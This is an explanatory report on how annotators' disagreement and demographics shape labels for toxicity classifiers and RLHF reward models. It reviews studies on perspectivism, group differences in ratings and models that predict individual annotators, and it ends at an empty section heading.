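# Whose judgement counts: demographic features and simulated group perspectives in models trained on human ratings

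## Why it matters who rates the data

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements of text. A person, called an *annotator*, marks a comment as toxic or harmless, or picks the better of two chatbot answers. Each such judgement is a *rating*, and a model trained on many ratings learns to make similar judgements about text that nobody has rated. Annotators disagree a good deal, partly along lines of race, age, gender or politics. Training usually reduces their ratings to a single view, with no record of whose view it is. Some researchers have tried to recover that information by training models on who gave each rating, and others by asking a language model to judge as a member of a particular group would.

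### From ratings to a trained model

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) describe the typical procedure. A developer pays several annotators to rate each item and merges their ratings into one *aggregated label*, usually by majority vote, though averaging is also common. A model then trains on the texts and their aggregated labels. The developer tests the model by comparing its predictions with the labels on items held out of training.

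Suppose five annotators read a comment telling a woman to leave football to people who understand it. Three rate it harmless and two rate it toxic. The *label distribution*, the share of annotators who chose each possible rating, is 60% harmless and 40% toxic. The training data keep only the majority label, "harmless", just as they would if all five had agreed. The two who objected may have been the only women among the five, but finding out would require the separate ratings and some *demographic features*, which are recorded facts about the annotators such as age, gender, race, education or political affiliation. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, note that few public datasets have included information about annotators' identity, though the number is growing. Testing does not reveal the disagreement either, because the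 test labels are also decided by majority vote, and a model that always sides with the majority gets a perfect score.

Content filters are one common use of such models. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Developers also used it to build language models. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data and 61 used it to test language models' output. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that used it in these ways. Yet Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. The service closes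 on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the models trained on data it filtered will outlast it.

Chatbots depend on ratings too, by a slightly longer route. Developers first train a *base model*, which learns only to continue text. Further training to follow instructions turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind that people talk to. A common way to shape its behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

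1. Annotators rank possible answers.
2. Where several people ranked the same answers, the developer merges their rankings.
3. A *reward model* trains on the results until it can give any answer a score.
4. The language model trains to write answers that score well.

A preference that most annotators share can affect everything an assistant writes, so it matters who the annotators are. Companies have selected them differently. Coyne recounts that OpenAI, for its 2022 InstructGPT model, tended to turn away annotators who agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time. For a paper from the same year, Anthropic did not filter its annotators by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Some developers now replace annotators with a language model that does the ranking, guided by written principles. But people still chose those principles, and the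 model interprets them based on the text it was trained on.

### Two ways the majority prevails

The vote is the obvious way to lose the two annotators' ratings, but skipping it mostly does not preserve them.

If the developer keeps all five ratings and trains on each one, the training data contains the same comment five times, labelled "harmless" three times and "toxic" twice, with nothing to distinguish the five annotators. Training reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the ratings. If the model has to give one answer, "harmless" produces two errors and "toxic" produces three, so training favours "harmless". If the model can give a probability, the usual loss is smallest at 40% toxic, which is better because it preserves the label distribution. But a platform has to keep the comment or remove it, and if it removes only comments that score above 50%,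 the two annotators who chose "toxic" are overruled at the last step instead of the first. Gordon and colleagues identify both the vote and the loss as reasons why a classifier ends up reflecting the majority's view.

The standard method for training reward models assumes that an answer *a* has some usefulness *u(a)*, and that annotators prefer *a* to *b* with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the case where the comparisons come from people with different preferences and the model has no information about who made which comparison. It proves that, with unlimited data, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, averaged over all the alternatives. The ranking therefore reflects how many people prefer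 an answer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes the chatbot 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 10 points more useful to the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises average usefulness by 1.2 points per user. But four out of five people prefer answers that leave it out, so a reward model trained on their comparisons learns to score mentions of the grant lower. The researchers also show that a model fitted by least squares to people's numerical usefulness scores would have learned the average and so favoured mentioning the grant, which means that part of the problem comes from asking people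 only which answer they prefer.

One remedy is to tell the model who gave each rating. Jury learning, for example, predicts every annotator's rating separately and lets the model's owner choose whose predictions decide. This helps only if the model predicts annotators in the minority well. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets that keep each annotator's ratings separate. The more an annotator disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted that annotator's ratings. They found no significant evidence that predictions were worse for annotators who had supplied fewer ratings, so a shortage of data from each dissenter is probably not the explanation. Some of these annotators may just have been careless, which would make their ratings hard for any model to predict.

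Evaluating predictions of individual annotators' ratings requires comparing each prediction with that person's actual rating. A common measure is *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted rating and the real one. Suppose three annotators rate a comment 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the model predicts 3 for each of them. The prediction matches the average rating exactly, but the errors for the three annotators are 2, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 1.33.

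### How often annotators disagree

It matters who rates the data because splits like three to two are common in tasks that touch on social life. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity dataset in which, on average, more than a third of annotators disagree with a verdict of "toxic", even after a correction for careless ratings. They also cite a misinformation task in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages.

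A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about which posts are hateful. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and the annotators were unanimous in calling only 1.3% hate speech. The high agreement rate therefore came mostly from tweets that were obviously not hate speech. About three quarters of the tweets that the majority called hateful had at least one dissenter.

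The same 2021 paper measured how this affects a classifier's apparent quality. It used *ROC AUC*, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. On a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, most of them rated by four to ten annotators, the best published model scored 0.95 against the aggregated labels, which made the task look nearly solved.

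Gordon and colleagues compared predictions with individual annotators' labels instead. People misread comments and change their minds, so they first removed this noise to avoid penalizing the classifier for it. The dataset held about 100,000 cases of an annotator rating the same comment again. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their ratings will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the observed rate of self-contradiction gives *p*. On comments that 55 to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which puts *p* at about 18%. Removing that much noise changes a 60–40 split to roughly 65–35.

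An imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer is perfect by definition against the aggregated labels, but it scored 0.73 against individual raters after a correction for slips. Without that correction it would have scored 0.70, so slips explain only a small part of the drop. A real classifier also fell, from 0.97 on the aggregated labels to 0.73 against individuals. Perhaps most important, the oracle matched just 49% of the individual "toxic" judgements, so about half of those judgements concerned comments that the majority considered harmless.

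The 0.73 is an estimate, and a second method of estimating slips gives 0.81. A model could also score somewhat higher on ROC AUC than the upper limit Gordon and colleagues propose, because their oracle answers only yes or no, while a model could rank comments by the share of people who object. That advantage would disappear once the platform had to make a decision. The basic result should still hold for better models than the long-obsolete classifier they tested, because the limit comes from the annotators, and one verdict cannot satisfy people who want opposite things. The problem nearly disappears where people agree. On a task of choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses, the oracle kept an accuracy of 99.7%.

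### Information or error

The older view is that each item has one right label and that disagreement between annotators is error. Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical method assumes a hidden true label for each item and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. On this view, the remedies for disagreement are clearer instructions and better annotators.

The rival view is *perspectivism*, which holds that disagreement in subjective tasks is information. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two versions. Weak perspectivism collects many ratings per item but still reduces them to one label. Strong perspectivism keeps them all through training or testing. They say the easiest way to keep them is to repeat each text once for every rating, the arrangement that failed the two annotators above. Researchers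 who keep every rating must still decide how to use them.

The older view has good evidence on its side. Xu and Jurgens report a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, and a person who contradicts themselves is not expressing a stable perspective. Instructions also work, if they are thorough. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets:

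| What the group received | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the tweet hateful | 73.9% |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% |

The experiment is small, but the gap is large. The short definition made no difference, which is a problem for the many datasets that give annotators little more than that. The detailed guidelines got 20 people to apply their writer's view of what is hateful, but people can still disagree with that view.

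Developers sometimes need annotators to apply a fixed standard. A platform with a published content policy, for example, wants its filter to follow the policy, so an annotator who substitutes a personal opinion has made a mistake. Röttger and colleagues call this approach *prescriptive* annotation, as opposed to *descriptive* annotation, which asks people what they themselves think. They criticize datasets whose creators did not deliberately choose either approach.

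Coyne reaches a similar conclusion by asking what role annotators play. If they stand in for the designers, their disagreement is noise, and if they supply evidence about a fact, it is mostly noise. If they supply evidence about what a community thinks, their disagreement is the thing to measure. If they have a say because they represent the public, dismissing those who disagree defeats the purpose of asking them.

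This division seems right, but majority vote isn't safe just because an answer can be checked. Basile and colleagues point out that on hard items most annotators can be wrong while the real experts are a minority, and they cite studies of medical diagnosis with very low agreement. One study, on grading slides of ovarian cancer, found a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A tumour's grade is not a matter of perspective, but a simple vote could still pick the wrong one.

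In real datasets, some disagreement comes from differences in judgement and some from mistakes, and the two are hard to separate. If one annotator rates a comment "toxic" and four rate it "harmless", the one could have caught an insult the others missed or clicked the wrong button. Asking the same person again helps to tell which. Comparing annotators also helps, because carelessness is a poor explanation when people who share a background keep objecting to the same comments. This is the main reason to record demographic features, though it leaves open how much of the disagreement they account for.

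## How much of the disagreement demographics explain

In most datasets that record them, demographic features explain only a small part of the disagreement between annotators. This can be true even when the gap between groups is large. Suppose two groups of equal size judge the same comment, and 40% of the first group and 60% of the second call it toxic. The gap is 20 percentage points, but someone who predicts each annotator's answer from their group's majority view will be right only 60% of the time.

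Researchers usually express this as the *share of variance* that group membership explains. Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. If "toxic" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the mean over both groups is 0.5, every rating lies 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. Replacing each person's rating with their group's average, 0.4 or 0.6, gives values that lie 0.1 from the mean, so their variance is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 of 0.25, or 4% of the variance, and the other 96% is disagreement between members of the same group.

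For two equal groups with an overall average of 50%, the share of variance explained is the square of the gap between the groups. A 10-point gap explains 1% of the variance, and even a 50-point gap explains only 25%. So a share of 3% or 5% doesn't mean that the groups agree.

### Differences between groups in the US and across countries

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. The annotators rated how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite emails are, rewrote emails to sound more polite, and answered questions about a passage of text.

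In the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 1,500 comments from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate the effect of each demographic feature while holding the others fixed. Black annotators rated the same comments roughly 0.29 points more offensive than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Education had no significant effect on offensiveness ratings, but it did on politeness ratings, with college graduates rating the same emails 0.15 points less polite than people who had finished only high school.

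Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly on offensiveness and differed by 0.04 points on politeness. Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks*, also found mostly no significant gender differences, in tasks ranging from judging emotion to supposedly objective ones.

The POPQUORN differences are less certain than the reported significance levels imply. The regression adjusts for the comment but not for the annotator, so 50 ratings from one unusually severe annotator count as 50 independent observations. In the question-answering task, people with a graduate degree also scored somewhat higher than people with only a high school education. Those questions mostly have correct answers, so differences between groups do not always reflect differences in perspective.

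Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with scores that the same comments had received in an earlier dataset. White annotators' averages correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier annotators were probably white, but noise alone could produce most of the difference, because annotators in this dataset agree so little with one another. A sample that mirrors the US population has only one or two Black annotators per comment, and an average of one or two ratings is much noisier than an average of six.

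The largest comparison between countries, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), collected offensiveness ratings of 4,554 English-language comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. At least three people in every region rated each comment. An earlier analysis of the same data, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 0.80 in Oceania, on a five-point scale that starts at 0. The differences remained after adjustment for age, gender and socio-economic status. They shrank, but did not disappear, when annotators received a definition of extremely offensive language.

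In the same analysis, countries account for 2.9% of the variance and regions for 0.7%. Differences between individuals account for 39.5%, meaning some people consistently rate comments higher than others do. With thousands of annotators, researchers can be confident that a difference exists even when it is small. Everyone in the study read English well and belonged to an online survey panel, so the results may understate how much the countries' populations differ.

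### The share across many tasks

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of the variance in ten sets of ratings, including two from POPQUORN, is explained by what they call persona variables. These are demographic features plus, where a dataset recorded them, attitudes and habits such as media use. In a regression with a separate baseline for each text, the persona variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance.

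Those percentages are shares of all the variance, including differences between texts. Nearly everyone rates a slur as more offensive than a recipe, for example, and no fact about the annotators could explain that. Hu and Collier also report how much variance the texts account for. Subtracting that from the total leaves the disagreement about the same text, and the share of this disagreement that demographics explain is the more relevant number here. The last column of the table gives this share for seven of the ten.

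| What people judged | Information about the annotators | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of actions, annotators in 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5% | 1% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% | 3% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 10% |
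| Irony in social media posts | Demographics | 9.1% | 11% |
| Acceptability of actions, mostly US annotators | Demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
| Toxicity of social media posts | Demographics, attitudes, habits | 10.6% | 14% |

Even the highest figure leaves about 85% of the disagreement unexplained. By contrast, persona variables explained 72% of the variance in a similar regression Hu and Collier ran on how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. They suggest that US politics is polarized enough to make votes predictable, while a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation. That seems plausible, but the election survey also recorded political attitudes, which are much more closely related to a vote than age or race is to a toxicity rating.

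The regression may also miss some group differences, because it estimates a single effect for each group across all texts. It can detect that Black annotators rate comments higher in general, but if they rate some comments higher and others lower, the differences cancel out. The missed differences matter for particular comments but are probably small overall, since *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that no single demographic feature explained more than 6.2% of the variation within items in three datasets, including POPQUORN and D3CODE.

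### Content about the annotator's own group

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, show how such differences cancel. They had three pools of US annotators rate the same 25,500 news-site comments, with five ratings per comment from each pool. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and another third mentioned LGBTQ people. One pool consisted of African Americans and one of LGBTQ people. The comparison pool excluded members of both groups, so it was not a random sample.

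Across all comments, the pools barely differed on toxicity. The comparison pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's, a difference of at most about one percentage point. The difference between the comparison and African American pools was smaller and not statistically significant. Recruitment may have narrowed the gaps, since every rater had to score at least 75% on a test of how to apply the toxicity categories, although the test left out ambiguous comments about the two groups.

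On about 12% of comments, however, a pool's average rating differed from the comparison pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the differences went in both directions. One comment pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims were white. Every African American annotator who rated it called it toxic, and nobody in the comparison pool did. Another comment predicted that a man who shot two police officers would be called mentally ill rather than a terrorist because he was white. Everyone in the comparison pool who rated that one called it toxic, and no African American annotator did, so averaging the two comments would show no difference between the pools.

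About 71% of the comments with these large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments where the pools' averages matched. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for recruiting annotators from the groups that comments discuss. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because averages of five ratings will sometimes differ by a point even when both pools come from the same population, and the paper gives no estimate of how often. Comments about identity may also divide people within each pool.

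D3CODE offers a somewhat better comparison, because Davani and colleagues drew half of its comments from ones that annotators had already disagreed on. Majority verdicts still differed more between regions on comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation than on these disputed ones. This shows that such comments are contentious across cultures, but it doesn't show that members of the groups mentioned rate them differently from everyone else.

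Researchers need many annotators per item to measure a group's view of a single item, but most datasets have only three to five. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which users had tried to provoke unsafe replies. A second part of DICES has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 annotators from the US and India.

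*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a DICES conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Among Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of white annotators. If the two groups are treated as equal in size, race explains about 12% of the variance in their ratings, three times as much as in the 40–60 example. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and with 23 Black and 25 white annotators, the gap has a margin of error of about 27 points either way.

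Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear differences between most racial groups after controlling for other features. Differences appeared between *intersectional profiles*, which combine two or more demographic features. South Asian women were more likely than white annotators to call a conversation unsafe, while the odds of East Asian women doing so were less than half those of white men. A dataset that recorded only "Asian" or only "woman" would mix these two groups.

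Adding such combinations to the regression hardly improved its predictions, though, and each combination includes fewer annotators. The study had only ten Indigenous annotators. It estimates that Indigenous annotators with a high school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as comparable white annotators to report unsafe content, but the plausible range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so they may have been equally or slightly less likely to do so.

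### Attitudes, experience and carelessness

People who share a race or gender can hold very different beliefs, and beliefs sometimes predict ratings much better than race or gender does. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their views. Black annotators rated the five anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Given the study's mix of annotators, that gap explains about 1% of the variance in ratings. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, correlated at −0.51 with the same ratings and so explained 26% of the variance (the square of the correlation). Political leaning explained 14%.

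These shares describe each person's average rating over five posts. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so the shares would be lower for single posts. The comparison between race and beliefs is still fair. But part of the result is nearly circular, because one of the five posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and people who agree with that are bound to find the post less offensive.

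Beliefs explained much less of the variation in ratings of the other posts. For posts in African American English, a dialect that toxicity classifiers often flag by mistake, questionnaire answers explained under 1% of the variance in how racist annotators found the posts, and white and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. For posts with swearwords, attachment to tradition explained about 6%. Developers deciding which facts about annotators to record therefore have to consider what the annotators will rate.

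Group differences can also arise through attitudes. In the D3CODE data, people who cared more about protecting others from harm generally gave higher offensiveness ratings, and regional differences in this concern accounted for part of the difference in ratings between regions. Ratings also vary with people's experiences, which demographic features capture only roughly. Homan and colleagues cite a study of 17,280 annotators by Kumar and colleagues, in which people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to call a post toxic.

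Some of the remaining disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and some from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators (15%) from the US part of DICES for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same answer, although the group was paid and fairly closely supervised. Their scoring rule may also amplify the mistakes of those who remained, since it counts a conversation as unsafe if an annotator answers "yes" to any of 16 detailed questions. But carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the 39.5% that D3CODE attributes to individuals, because random errors would not make one person's ratings consistently higher than another's. Some of that 39.5% may come from people using a five-point scale differently, so that one person's 3 means the same as another's 2.

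### From groups to individuals

In the 40–60 example, the second group finds the comment toxic more often, but 40% of its members don't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a particular member does. Inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group is the *ecological fallacy*. Two people from the same group would agree about this comment 52% of the time, and two people from different groups 48% of the time. Of all the people who call the comment toxic, 40% belong to the group that mostly considers it harmless.

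The fallacy also applies to explanations. Davani and colleagues (2023) separated each annotator's concern about harm into their country's average and their own distance from that average. People who scored one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect for the country averages was 0.27, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A pattern among countries would not show how two people in the same country differ.

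A 4% share can still matter when the decision concerns a whole group. If each group has a million members on a platform, 200,000 more people in the second group than in the first object to the comment. The choice of annotators can also change the label. Suppose a developer hires five annotators from one group and takes a majority vote. A panel from the first group will label the comment toxic 32% of the time, and a panel from the second 68%. The 20-point gap between the groups becomes a 37-point gap between the panels' labels, and hiring more annotators from the same group widens it further.

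One comment in D3CODE, for example, complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most annotators in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania judged it offensive, while most in the other four regions judged it not offensive. A company that recruited all its annotators in Western Europe would have trained its filter on the opposite label from one that recruited in North America. With as few as three annotators per region, though, one person could have reversed a region's verdict.

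## Training models on who gave each rating

An *annotator model* predicts how a particular annotator, rather than the average one, would rate an item. It needs some information about that person, such as demographic features, answers to a questionnaire or earlier ratings. The simplest kind is an *annotator ID*, a code that identifies who gave a rating but contains no other information about them. Demographic features explain only a small share of the disagreement in most datasets, so they should improve predictions for individuals only slightly. In most experiments the improvement is indeed small. In a few it is much larger, perhaps partly because a detailed enough profile identifies a person almost as well as an ID does.

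### One output per annotator

The simplest design gives every annotator a separate output. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built it as follows:

1. BERT, a small language model, reads a post and turns it into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A separate output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a prediction of that annotator's rating.
3. During training, only the annotators who rated the post count towards the loss. If three out of 18 rated it, training adjusts those three output layers and the shared BERT model.
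4. For a new post, the model predicts a rating for all 18 annotators.

For the football comment that split five annotators three to two, a good model of this kind would predict "harmless" three times and "toxic" twice. The developer can still take a majority vote, but the predictions preserve the disagreement until then.

Davani and colleagues tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had checked for hate speech. They measured *F1*, a score out of 100 that is high only if the model finds most of the hateful posts and most of the posts it flags are hateful. An ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 57.3 at predicting the majority's label. The model with 18 outputs scored 59.5 on the same task, although it never trained on a majority label. Eighteen separate models scored 53.5, because each learned from a single person's ratings, and they took seven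 times as long to train.

Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent. Two posts with the same insult can get opposite labels just because different people rated them, whereas one person's ratings are more consistent. The paper reports an F1 of 63.2 for predicting individual annotators' ratings, but it gives no score for the ordinary model on that task, so it doesn't show how much the separate outputs help predict them. The more useful result is probably that disagreement among the 18 outputs tracked disagreement among annotators better than the usual measures of a model's confidence did. A platform could use disagreement among the outputs to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

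This design needs a lot of data from each person. The Gab annotators averaged about 4,800 ratings each. On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit posts, the model outperformed the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. When the researchers dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 ratings, it did better on four of the six, though the differences were mostly within the noise. As a remedy, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes sorting annotators into clusters that tend to agree and training one output per cluster. It reports better predictions than either majority labels or one output per person, with fewer resources.

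### An extra layer for each group

Davani and colleagues' model has no information about the annotators except their ratings. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added demographic features by inserting a layer between the shared language model and each annotator's output. In the gender version, the numbers representing a post pass through one layer if the annotator is a woman and another if the annotator is a man, then through that annotator's own output. Patterns shared across women's ratings can shape the women's layer.

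For the experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 annotators, a sample of the dataset by Kumar and colleagues. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time. In a control version, they shuffled the annotators among the groups at random to check whether any gain came from the features or just from having an extra layer.

Adding group layers brought no clear gain. For men's ratings, F1 was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with layers for the real groups and 67.6 with layers for random groups. For women's ratings, it was 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was statistically significant for any feature, and for most groups the random version had the highest average.

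This comparison tests whether a person's group adds anything once the model has an output trained on that person's own ratings. Group membership could still be useful where those ratings are missing. The individual outputs were also trained on few ratings, since annotators supplied 22 on average and only three quarters of those went into training. The jury learning paper made the opposite comparison, adding individual information to a model that already had the group.

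### Profiles written into the input

A language model can instead read a description of the annotator along with the text. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same toxicity dataset, whose annotators had also answered questions about their lives online. Their model reads a sentence giving the person's survey answers (for example, that they use web forums and consider toxic comments a frequent problem), a sentence giving their demographic features, and the comment. It then predicts the person's rating, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). Unlike a model with one output per annotator, it can make a prediction for anyone who fills in the questionnaire.

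| Information added to the comment | Average error on individual ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics and survey answers together cut the error by 22%, a far bigger effect than the group layers had. IDs made the predictions worse in every combination. Fleisig and colleagues trained a second model to guess which group a comment targets, so that the system could predict how members of that group would rate it. This model named exactly the right groups for 58% of the 100 comments they checked by hand. Even so, the error in predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

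*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) uses annotators' demographics to predict how much the annotators of a text will disagree, measured as the share who depart from the majority. On social media posts with three annotators each, the model's F1 was 66.0 with the text alone and 65.4 with all three annotators' demographics added to the input. It was 85.6 when the input was three copies of each post, each with one annotator's demographics.

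The jump is hard to attribute to demographics, because the version that lists all three people contains the same information and more but didn't help. Wan and colleagues note that copying each post amounts to oversampling. If copies of one post ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could have memorized the answer. On their second dataset, about everyday social norms, even the copied version scored no higher on F1 than the text alone, although its squared error was much lower.

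Wan and colleagues then replaced the real annotators with 140 artificial profiles, one for every combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges. For most texts in the social norms data, the predicted disagreement hardly depended on the profile. They take this to mean that these texts are controversial or not regardless of who reads them. It could equally mean that the model had learned not to use the profiles.

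### IDs and demographics on new texts and new people

The most thorough comparison is *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which combines five existing datasets into a collection of 21,632 texts with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, all in the US. Annotators judged how intimate a tweet is, how offensive a Reddit comment is, how polite an email is, whether a chatbot conversation is safe, and whether a tweet is positive or negative. The offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN and the safety ratings from DICES. All five datasets record annotators' age, gender, race and education.

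The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to read an input and output one of the possible ratings. They compared four kinds of input:

- the text alone;
- the text and the annotator's four demographic features;
- the text and the annotator's ID, written as a number;
- the text, the ID and the features.

An input of the last kind might begin by identifying the rater as annotator 72, a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. Each model had to predict the individual annotator's rating. The score was again F1, averaged over the possible ratings so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. The researchers repeated every training run 30 times with different random seeds, which let them detect quite small differences.

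They also split the data in two ways. In one test, the texts were new but the model had trained on other ratings by the same annotators. Demographics improved the predictions a little on all five tasks. IDs improved them much more, and adding demographics to IDs didn't help further. In the other test, the annotators were new, though the model might have trained on other people's ratings of the same texts. Neither demographics nor IDs made any appreciable difference. A new annotator's ID can't help, since it wasn't in the training data. But if the model had learned how, say, older Black women tend to rate comments, that knowledge should have helped it predict the ratings of an older Black woman who wasn't in the training data.

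Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model in the first test had used some demographic profiles as IDs for individual annotators. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 who had finished high school or less. His profile identifies him, so a model can use it to link his ratings to one another. To check this, the researchers compared annotators with unique profiles to those with the most common ones. Adding demographics produced large gains for annotators with unique profiles but no consistent gains for the others.

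They mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had more distinctive experiences, which affect their ratings more. That might be true of some of them, but a model couldn't learn it as a general pattern from one person per profile. The proxy explanation also explains why demographics stopped helping once the model had the rater's ID.

The test on new people is weak for two of the models, which had few annotators from whom to learn the effects of four features and their combinations. The safety model trained on 86 annotators and the offensiveness model on 183. But the sentiment model trained on 1,036, and demographics didn't help there either.

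A more serious problem is that F1 can miss real differences between groups. Suppose 20% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic. The best single guess for every member of both groups is "harmless", so a model that predicts both percentages perfectly scores no better than one that ignores group. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they trained four language models on three datasets, including DICES and POPQUORN. Adding demographics slightly lowered accuracy on individual ratings, from 58.3% to between 56.5% and 58.0%. Yet when they averaged the predictions for each text over its annotators, the squared error against the real average fell from 0.120 to 0.095, or to 0.075 when the model also generated reasoning about how the profile might affect the rating. Individual differences largely cancel in an average, which makes a small group effect easier to see, but the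 effect is still of little use for predicting one person's rating.

Annotator IDs also helped the models in *Beyond Demographics* reproduce disagreement. Orlikowski and colleagues compared the predicted label distribution for each text with the real one. The text-only model did much worse on texts that divided the annotators than on texts where they mostly agreed. Adding IDs nearly closed this gap on every task except offensiveness. A model can use individuals' ratings to learn which texts people will disagree about, without any explanation of why they disagree.

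### Why the 22% gain looks so different

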